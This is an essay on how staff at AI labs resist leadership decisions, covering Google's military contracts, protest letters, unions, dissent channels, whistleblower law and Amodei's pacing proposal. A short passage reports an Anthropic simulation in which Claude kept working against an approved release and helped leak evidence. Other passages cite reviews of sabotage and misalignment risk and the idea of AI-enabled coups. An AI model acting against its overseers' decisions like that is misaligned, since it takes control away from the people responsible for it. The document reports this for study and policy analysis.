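Project Maven used AI to analyze video from military drones. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's role in it, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. As *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) points out, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, so the protest ended Google's involvement but did not stop the project.

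Google's staff didn't keep the company out of military work for long. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance from its public website. In April 2026, it agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Hundreds of its AI researchers had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, warning that AI systems can centralize power and make mistakes (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). The number of signers later grew to about 1,000, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

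*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's agreement with the Pentagon says the company's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts think this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, complained that Google couldn't veto any use and had promised to change its safety filters at the government's request.

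The gain of 2018 didn't last, partly because the pledge was only company policy. Google's leaders had made it under pressure and could withdraw it when the pressure was gone. Employees had not won the right to take part in the next decision.

Google had also made it harder for staff to organize. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal or the letter against it. In Granovetter's model, cautious people join a protest only when they see others join, so closing the places where staff talk can stop a protest without changing anyone's opinion.

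The job market had changed too. Laura Nolan thought that layoffs had weakened staff's bargaining power, especially as executives hoped AI might replace engineers. Refusing had also become riskier for Google itself, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for rejecting them.

These explanations come mostly from people who opposed the deal. Google's leaders may have become more convinced that they should work with the military, in which case a stronger protest might still have failed.

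Military work has also become harder to separate from other work, which may be the most important change in the long run. Maven applied AI to one military task, so engineers could refuse to work on that task. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a general-purpose model that Google was already building for all its customers. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning for students and programmers also improves it for the military, and she can't withhold her work from just one customer. Staff who want to stop the military use now have to threaten to stop work on the whole product, which is a much bigger step than refusing to join a drone project.

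### Letters, a court brief and a resignation

In late February 2026, before Google signed its deal and as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were failing, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The letter was explicitly meant to show employees where their colleagues stood, with the stated aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). It accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. The organizers checked that signers were real employees but let them stay anonymous. Anonymity protected people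 who feared for their jobs, but it made the letter less useful to undecided colleagues, who could see how many people had signed but not always who they were.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first day. By March there were nearly 900. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI up to 10,000, so the signers made up less than half a percent of the combined workforce. This comparison is a little unfair because most of Google's employees don't work on AI and are easier to replace than its AI researchers. Still, the share is far below the nine in ten OpenAI employees who had signed in November 2023.

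The signers also asked leaders to refuse without saying what they would do if the leaders didn't. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Sam Altman later apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT by then, so it is hard to say how much the employees influenced his decision.

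Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. She objected to surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and to lethal weapons that act without human authorization, calling these "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about how the company had decided, so a slower process might have satisfied her even if it had led to a contract. Hundreds of people were willing to sign a letter, but when Nolan wrote about the dispute in March, Kalinowski was the only employee she could name who had left over it.

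Hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing it would make the United States less competitive in AI. They signed as individuals, and one of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had earlier received a letter from more than 100 of Google's AI employees, who wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*).

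The brief was probably safer to sign than the letters, because it criticized the government and didn't ask the signers' own employers to give anything up. Someone could support it and still think Google should sell Gemini to the Pentagon. The following month, Google did sell it, on terms that Anthropic had refused, even though Google's chief scientist had publicly supported Anthropic.

### The DeepMind union

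In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain tried to make their protest more permanent by asking Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the Communication Workers Union, 98% of its DeepMind members who voted supported the plan. The vote did not include all staff, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,000 people the unions would represent supported the plan.

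They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for each employee's right to refuse work on moral grounds. Unlike anything the Maven protesters won, these last two demands would still apply to the next contract. The union also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. This suits a general-purpose model better than refusing to work on one project, but taking part is much more demanding.

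On May 20, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public mediation service. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson said the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". When a union wins recognition through Britain's legal process, the employer normally has to bargain only over these three subjects. The unions could therefore win recognition without gaining the right to negotiate over Google's dealings with the Pentagon.

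Recognition would also give members representatives chosen by staff and a way to talk to one another that Google doesn't control. One researcher also hoped for a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on its board. The researcher said that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had always depended on making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

### When leaders sign too

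*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, has 1,171 signers, more than any of the year's protest letters. But Amodei and the chief scientists of several labs also signed it. It asks the US government to help pace AI development, but it doesn't ask the labs themselves to slow down, and the signers don't promise to refuse any work.

The number of signers is therefore weak evidence of how many would oppose their leaders. An engineer at Anthropic took little risk in signing something her chief executive had also signed. She may have thought hard about it and agreed, or she may have assumed that he knew best, in which case she signed out of deference. Somewhat fewer people signed "We Will Not Be Divided", but their signatures are better evidence of independence, at least for those who signed publicly.

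Each lab is like one of Granovetter's testers, willing to slow down if enough others do but afraid to go first. If fear of competitors is the obstacle, executives need to hear from one another that they would slow down. A statement signed by leaders can provide that assurance, while a protest or any number of junior signatures can't. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing these voluntarily before the government got involved.

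Staff can also use such a statement later. An engineer who thinks a release is too fast can remind her director that the chief executive has publicly asked for the ability to slow down. This doesn't oblige anyone to delay the release, but it makes her harder to dismiss as an extremist.

### What happens when AI does the work

Staff who refuse work have bargaining power only while the company needs them, and AI labs are working to need fewer of them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

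Suppose a lab has 200 engineers who do equal amounts of work, and half of them go on strike. Without AI, the lab would lose 50% of its output. If agents could take over 46% of the strikers' work, it would lose only 27%. At March's success rate, it would have lost about 39%. The loss also depends on the type of work, and would be about 11% if all the engineers monitored training runs and about 38% if they all wrote serving code.

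These results are rough because the figures cover only tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to agents. Tasks also depend on each other, so the half that agents can't do may hold up the rest. Someone also has to notice when an agent has failed, and the staff best able to do that might be on strike.

For a while, automation could make some employees more powerful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If thousands of agents are waiting for approval from a few people, those people can stop a great deal of work by stepping away. But companies have an obvious reason to automate these approvals next. A small group is also easier for leaders to choose carefully, pay well and watch.

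Pistillo and colleagues divide the work that companies hand over to AI into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They find that the handover of doing research is nearly complete. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Companies are quickly handing over review too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decisions are the least automated, and senior people such as chief executives and chief scientists still make the most important ones.

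This order is bad for technical staff, because they do most of the research and review while leaders make the final decisions. If it continues, engineers will lose their bargaining power before executives lose any authority. Engineers will also see less of what happens inside the lab and have fewer chances to notice anything they might want to refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought point out that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and ordinary workers. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that check, especially if the systems were loyal to one person and only a few leaders had access to the best ones.

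Staff refusal has never been a very reliable check on leaders. The Manhattan Project found all the workers it needed, partly by not telling most of them what they were making, and Volkswagen's engineers built the cheating software after objecting to it twice. People whose cooperation is needed can refuse, but most of the time they don't. Their power to refuse can also protect bad arrangements as easily as good ones, since a group with scarce skills can block a decision that everyone else wants. Still, leaders who know that their staff might refuse have to consider what staff will accept. If that possibility disappeared, leaders would lose this reason for restraint, even if nobody had ever walked out.

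AI agents might sometimes refuse as well. *This is AI out of control* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a simulation by Anthropic in which Claude kept working against a release after a fictional version of Amodei had approved it, and helped an employee leak the evidence. But Anthropic called this misaligned behavior that it should reduce, and if the company succeeds, its agents will be more likely to comply.

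Staff who expect their bargaining power to shrink have a reason to use it soon and to ask for something that will outlast it. Leaders who cancel a contract can later sign another, as Google's employees discovered. A right to refuse work, or an outside body that can examine a release, could still protect the engineer with the unfinished tests once her company can run them without her.

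## What labs and lawmakers can change

The engineer's director could file her memo away and release the model on schedule because nothing required him to answer her. Other dangerous industries have tried to fix this problem, and AI labs and lawmakers are starting to borrow their methods. Most of these methods help staff who are afraid to object or think objecting is useless, but do less for staff who trust their leaders or never notice a decision to make.

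### Dissent channels

A dissent channel is a formal procedure for recording a professional disagreement and getting an answer from someone outside the chain of command. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has one of the most detailed. Staff who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted can file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. NRC (2023) sets out the steps of a DPO:

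1. The employee discusses the problem informally, usually with her supervisor.
2. If that fails, she submits a form explaining the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency ignores it. She may suggest people to judge the case. If she wants to hide her identity, a manager can submit the form for her.
3. A program manager checks within 10 business days that the case qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
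4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from her list if she provided one. Panel members shouldn't have authority over her, and as far as possible they shouldn't have helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues, investigates, and reports within 75 business days. Her motives and qualifications shouldn't affect its review.
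6. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and gives reasons in writing. The panel's advice isn't binding.
7. She has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

The agency aims to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, or about ten months in total, though complex cases can take longer. The employee has to carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees. She can go to the inspector general or Congress at any time, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

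This procedure mainly helps people who would otherwise stay silent because they expect to be ignored. It also makes it harder to lose track of who is responsible, since one manager has to sign the reasons. But that manager normally runs the office that produced the disputed document, so the independent judgment comes from a panel he can overrule.

Management can also influence the panel. *NRC's Decision Making*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an employee's objection to letting the Palo Verde nuclear plant run for weeks with one of its emergency generators out of service. One of the employee's candidates joined the panel, but managers chose the other three members. A majority sided with management, even though the panel's report made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals.

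Few people use the procedure. David Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated that staff filed fewer than a dozen DPOs a year (Lochbaum 2018, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). This could mean that informal talks settle most disagreements, or that people are afraid to file.

The agency itself studied that fear and published the results in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 2015 survey, 77% of employees said it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. About 62% were willing to file a DPO or a non-concurrence. About 15% were not, and 82% of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of staff thought using these procedures harms a career, and about half didn't know. An earlier audit found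 several people whose performance ratings fell just after they filed a non-concurrence, but it couldn't establish that the filing was the cause.

The agency blacked out the answers of people who had filed DPOs. Lochbaum obtained the missing page, which shows that everyone who answered the 2016 survey reported negative consequences, though he admits that "everyone" may have been one person. The study also found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years, and concluded that the data didn't prove reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum correctly replied that, under the agency's own definition, a workplace is "chilled" if several people merely believe that speaking up will lead to reprisal. For anyone designing a dissent channel, that belief matters as much as actual reprisal, because people decide whether to file based on what they expect.

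An internal review collected more than 400 complaints about the DPO and non-concurrence procedures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that the agency's records could confirm only one type of complaint, that cases took too long. After comparing the agency with NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer, the review recommended appointing an ombudsman to help people settle disputes informally. It also recommended publicizing outcomes more widely, which had improved survey results at the Food and Drug Administration. Managers and others interviewed for the review largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Such a hearing may be good for morale, but an AI lab that wants to prevent disasters should expect its dissent channel to change some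 decisions.

Written dissent can also help outsiders. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned the NRC about a sweeping revision of its safety rules and asked for non-concurrences that staff had filed. Legislators could ask for these objections because the agency had a procedure for recording them. Leo Szilard's petition, by contrast, stayed secret until 1958.

An AI lab couldn't simply copy the NRC's procedure, because it might release another model before answering an objection to the last one. It would need something closer to a non-concurrence, with a panel that works in days and a rule that the release waits for a written answer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a government-run project to build human-level AI, recommends that a dissent channel resolve concerns and not just report them. Under such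 a process, the engineer's director would have to explain in writing why the missing hacking tests didn't matter, and someone he doesn't supervise would read his explanation.

A regulator could also check whether staff feel free to use the channel. The NRC (2026) announced a formal letter to Holtec, a nuclear company, after an inspection found a chilled work environment there. No American agency inspects AI labs for this.

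### Legal protection

A dissent channel is of little use if the company can fire people for using it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

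- Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
- Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- Support open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The principles have no legal force, but lawmakers have since turned some of them into law. This table shows what protected staff, or might soon do so, in December 2026:

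| Law | Whom it protects | Protected reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, reported to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act | In force since January 2026 |
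| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody directly, but general state labor law protects employees, former employees and many contractors | Under the labor law, violations or a substantial and specific danger to the public, reported to a supervisor or public body | RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027; the labor law is in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees | Under that act, violations or a substantial and specific danger, reported to a supervisor or government agency | SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027; the Whistleblower Act is in force |
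| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations, security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, reported to the employer, federal officials or Congress | A bill introduced in May 2025, not yet law |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, reported to the company or authorities, and in some cases to the public | The directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

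SB 53 would probably protect the engineer with the unfinished tests, because her job is to assess risk. It wouldn't cover someone like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, although researchers in his position may be the first to notice a model's new ability. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mostly when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

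SB 53, the two general state laws and the federal bill all cover reports of dangers as well as illegal acts, but the danger has to be specific and substantial. Under SB 53, it must also pose a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These requirements are a problem for the engineer, who knows only that nobody has finished checking whether the model is dangerous.

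She may have a better argument under another part of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company's framework promises a full set of hacking tests, skipping half of them may be a violation, and she can report it without proving any danger. But a company can avoid such violations by promising less. The EU's AI Act makes this harder, since it requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models whatever their own frameworks say.

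Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a broader legal test that would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the engineer, but it might also cover almost any criticism of an AI lab, so it would suit confidential reports to a regulator better than publication.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its directors. This could help a board learn of problems that a chief executive would prefer to handle alone. But it may be hard to stay anonymous on a team of ten testers.

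There is little evidence on how well such laws work for AI. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate fraud cases they studied in health care, but only 14% in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. This suggests that rewards can persuade people to come forward, though health care is unusual in other ways too. A dangerous AI release usually involves no stolen money that could fund a reward.

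A law against retaliation helps only people who fear retaliation, and even for them the help may come late. An engineer might win a lawsuit two years after being fired, but if her visa depended on the job, she might have to leave the country long before then.

Congress may soon reconsider AI legislation. It had largely stalled by the end of November, but Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so supporters of the whistleblower bill will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by then.

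### Boards and committees that can stop a release

Better reporting helps only if someone can act on what people report. One way to keep someone from switching between the engineer's and the manager's roles, as Robert Lund did at Morton Thiokol, is to give those roles to different people. According to Harrison's review, NASA separates authority over a program from authority over technical questions. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended a more independent technical authority so that engineers responsible for safety would not depend on managers responsible for the schedule.

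OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of this independence. But a committee that has to intervene to stop a release may fail to do so because it is busy. If the company needs the committee's approval, the release waits until the committee has time to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to need approval for key decisions, such as training a new model, from a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. At set points, the project would also have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, a rule that would probably have stopped Challenger from launching when it did.

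Such a board would still depend on staff for information. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a risk-estimation team separate from the people who manage the risks. Otherwise the board might receive only the director's summary, which doesn't mention the missing tests.

A committee can also make deference worse. An engineer who knows that experts will review the release may assume they'll catch anything she misses, while the experts assume she would have told them about any problems. The committee can help avoid this by asking each tester directly what remains unfinished and whether she would release the model.

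### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators don't report to the chief executive or own shares in the company. METR, one of the two nonprofits that examined the Hugging Face breach, has had unusual access to Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the danger that models might automate AI research. Both reviews have an original and an updated version, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the reports. Outside criticism therefore seems to have had at least some effect on what the company published.

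METR's October 2026 review assessed a more serious claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This kind of safety is fragile because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

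METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still can't see these examples, so it has to trust METR's judgment of them.

As a small step, every evaluator could state whether information withheld from the public affected its conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report says that, except where noted, the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions.

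Evaluators can still miss problems they don't know to ask about. A log may record that the hacking tests passed but not that half of them never ran. An engineer could easily explain this if she felt free to talk, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made staff more reluctant to do so. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people staff can safely report to.

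Companies can also refuse access, or end it after a critical review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbors, which would protect outside evaluators from legal trouble for testing a public model in good faith but wouldn't give them access to unreleased ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The quality of these audits will depend on who pays the auditors and what they are allowed to see.

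### A right to refuse work

A conscience clause lets an employee decline certain work on moral grounds without losing her job. DeepMind's union has asked for one. Such a clause would help staff who are afraid to refuse, and anyone who used it would show colleagues that refusing is possible, as the fellow teachers who refused did in Milgram's experiments.

Medicine has more experience with such rules. British law lets health workers refuse to take part in abortions unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Glasgow midwives argued that this right also covered supervising other staff who took part, but in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014) the UK Supreme Court held that it covers only hands-on participation. A similar rule would protect few people at an AI lab. An engineer could refuse to adapt a model for choosing military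 targets, but probably couldn't refuse to improve the same model's reasoning for all its users.

American courts have also been reluctant to protect a researcher who refuses work because of a disputed risk. Grace Pierce, a physician at a drug company, refused to keep working on a medicine for children and others because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some studies had linked to cancer. She resigned after losing her role on the project, and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that companies may not fire employees for refusing to violate clear public policy, which can include a professional code of ethics. But it ruled against her because the danger was a matter of opinion and the company couldn't test the drug on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

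The court was relying on a regulator to catch any mistake. An AI engineer in the United States has no equivalent agency, so her reason to refuse is stronger than Pierce's. But she would have the same difficulty proving that the danger is more than a matter of opinion.

A right to refuse also has practical limits:

- A company can give the work to someone else, so the right protects the employee's conscience better than it protects the public.
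- It should not cover urgent work that keeps people safe, such as fixing a security flaw during an attack.
- A company can punish people quietly by moving them to dull projects. A good clause would guarantee comparable work and give an outside body the power to hear complaints.

The right to refuse may still be worth having because it places little burden on others. A lab can respect one engineer's refusal and still release the model, although it might struggle if many people refused at once.

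### Amodei's plan to slow down

None of these remedies answers an engineer who says that a less careful company will build the model if hers doesn't. Only a rule that binds all the leading companies could do that. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. His November sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts:

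1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the labs, with access similar to that of employees.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people keeping control. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
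5. The government could pace development by blocking risky training.

Amodei thinks a general pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". But leadership would decide when the company had reached that point. None of the five headings mentions dissent channels or whistleblowers.

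The waiting period would give staff time to object, but it would be too short for a procedure like the NRC's. The 135 business days in that procedure are about 190 calendar days, more than twice the longest wait Amodei suggests.

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators on its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), though smaller experiments continue. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If they are right, the delay is mainly useful as evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice, and the slowdown Amodei wants would need a law.

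Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit their own interests. They can do this by asking for rules that are expensive to follow. A hypothetical $10 million annual audit would cost 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

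In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf made a different objection to the September essay. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he favored regulation. But he doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. If every company has to slow down equally, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead.

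Amodei has an interest in how such a law turns out, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong. A waiting period would also have a downside for Anthropic, since it would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, giving competitors time to catch up. Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small companies and choosing evaluators without the labs' approval. They should also get technical advice from people who don't own shares in an AI company. The proposal would look much more like capture if Anthropic later opposed these safeguards.

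### The case against giving staff more power

Critics of employee activism at AI labs object that it is undemocratic, which is a strong argument against giving staff a veto. Nobody elected the engineers, and a few thousand well-paid specialists don't represent the public any better than executives do. If they could block military contracts, for example, they could overrule an elected government. The objection hardly applies to whistleblowing, because an engineer who tells a regulator about missing tests gives public officials more information and leaves the decision to them.

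Staff also share many of their employer's interests, and more worried people may never have joined. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back Sam Altman. Giving employees more committee seats could therefore make a lab less cautious. Outside members are a better safeguard than more staff votes.

People who are free to talk may also reveal something dangerous, such as instructions for making a virus or details that would help a thief steal a model, and a spy could pose as a whistleblower. Lawmakers can limit these risks by protecting some disclosures more than others. The EU's directive broadly protects reports to authorities but protects public disclosure only in certain situations, such as when the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. An AI law could do the same and also require regulators to keep technical details secret.

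Finally, staff can be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause, which would be valuable if they spotted a real danger but harmful if they were mistaken. Suppose 200 people work on a safe model, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly believing it is too dangerous to release. If they judge independently and any one of them can stop the release, the chance of a mistaken pause is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If ten of them have to object, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

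The higher threshold would still catch many real dangers. If the model were dangerous and each person had a 10% chance of noticing, about 20 would object on average, and the chance of fewer than ten objections would be below 1%. But if only the engineer and two other testers could see the problem, there would never be ten objections. A lab could handle such cases by letting any one person demand a quick outside review, while still requiring ten to stop the release.

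These calculations also depend on people making up their own minds. If they discuss the release first, one confident colleague could persuade nine others to object to a safe model, or to keep quiet about a dangerous one. A lab would learn more by asking each person privately before the meeting, and then telling everyone how many had objected.
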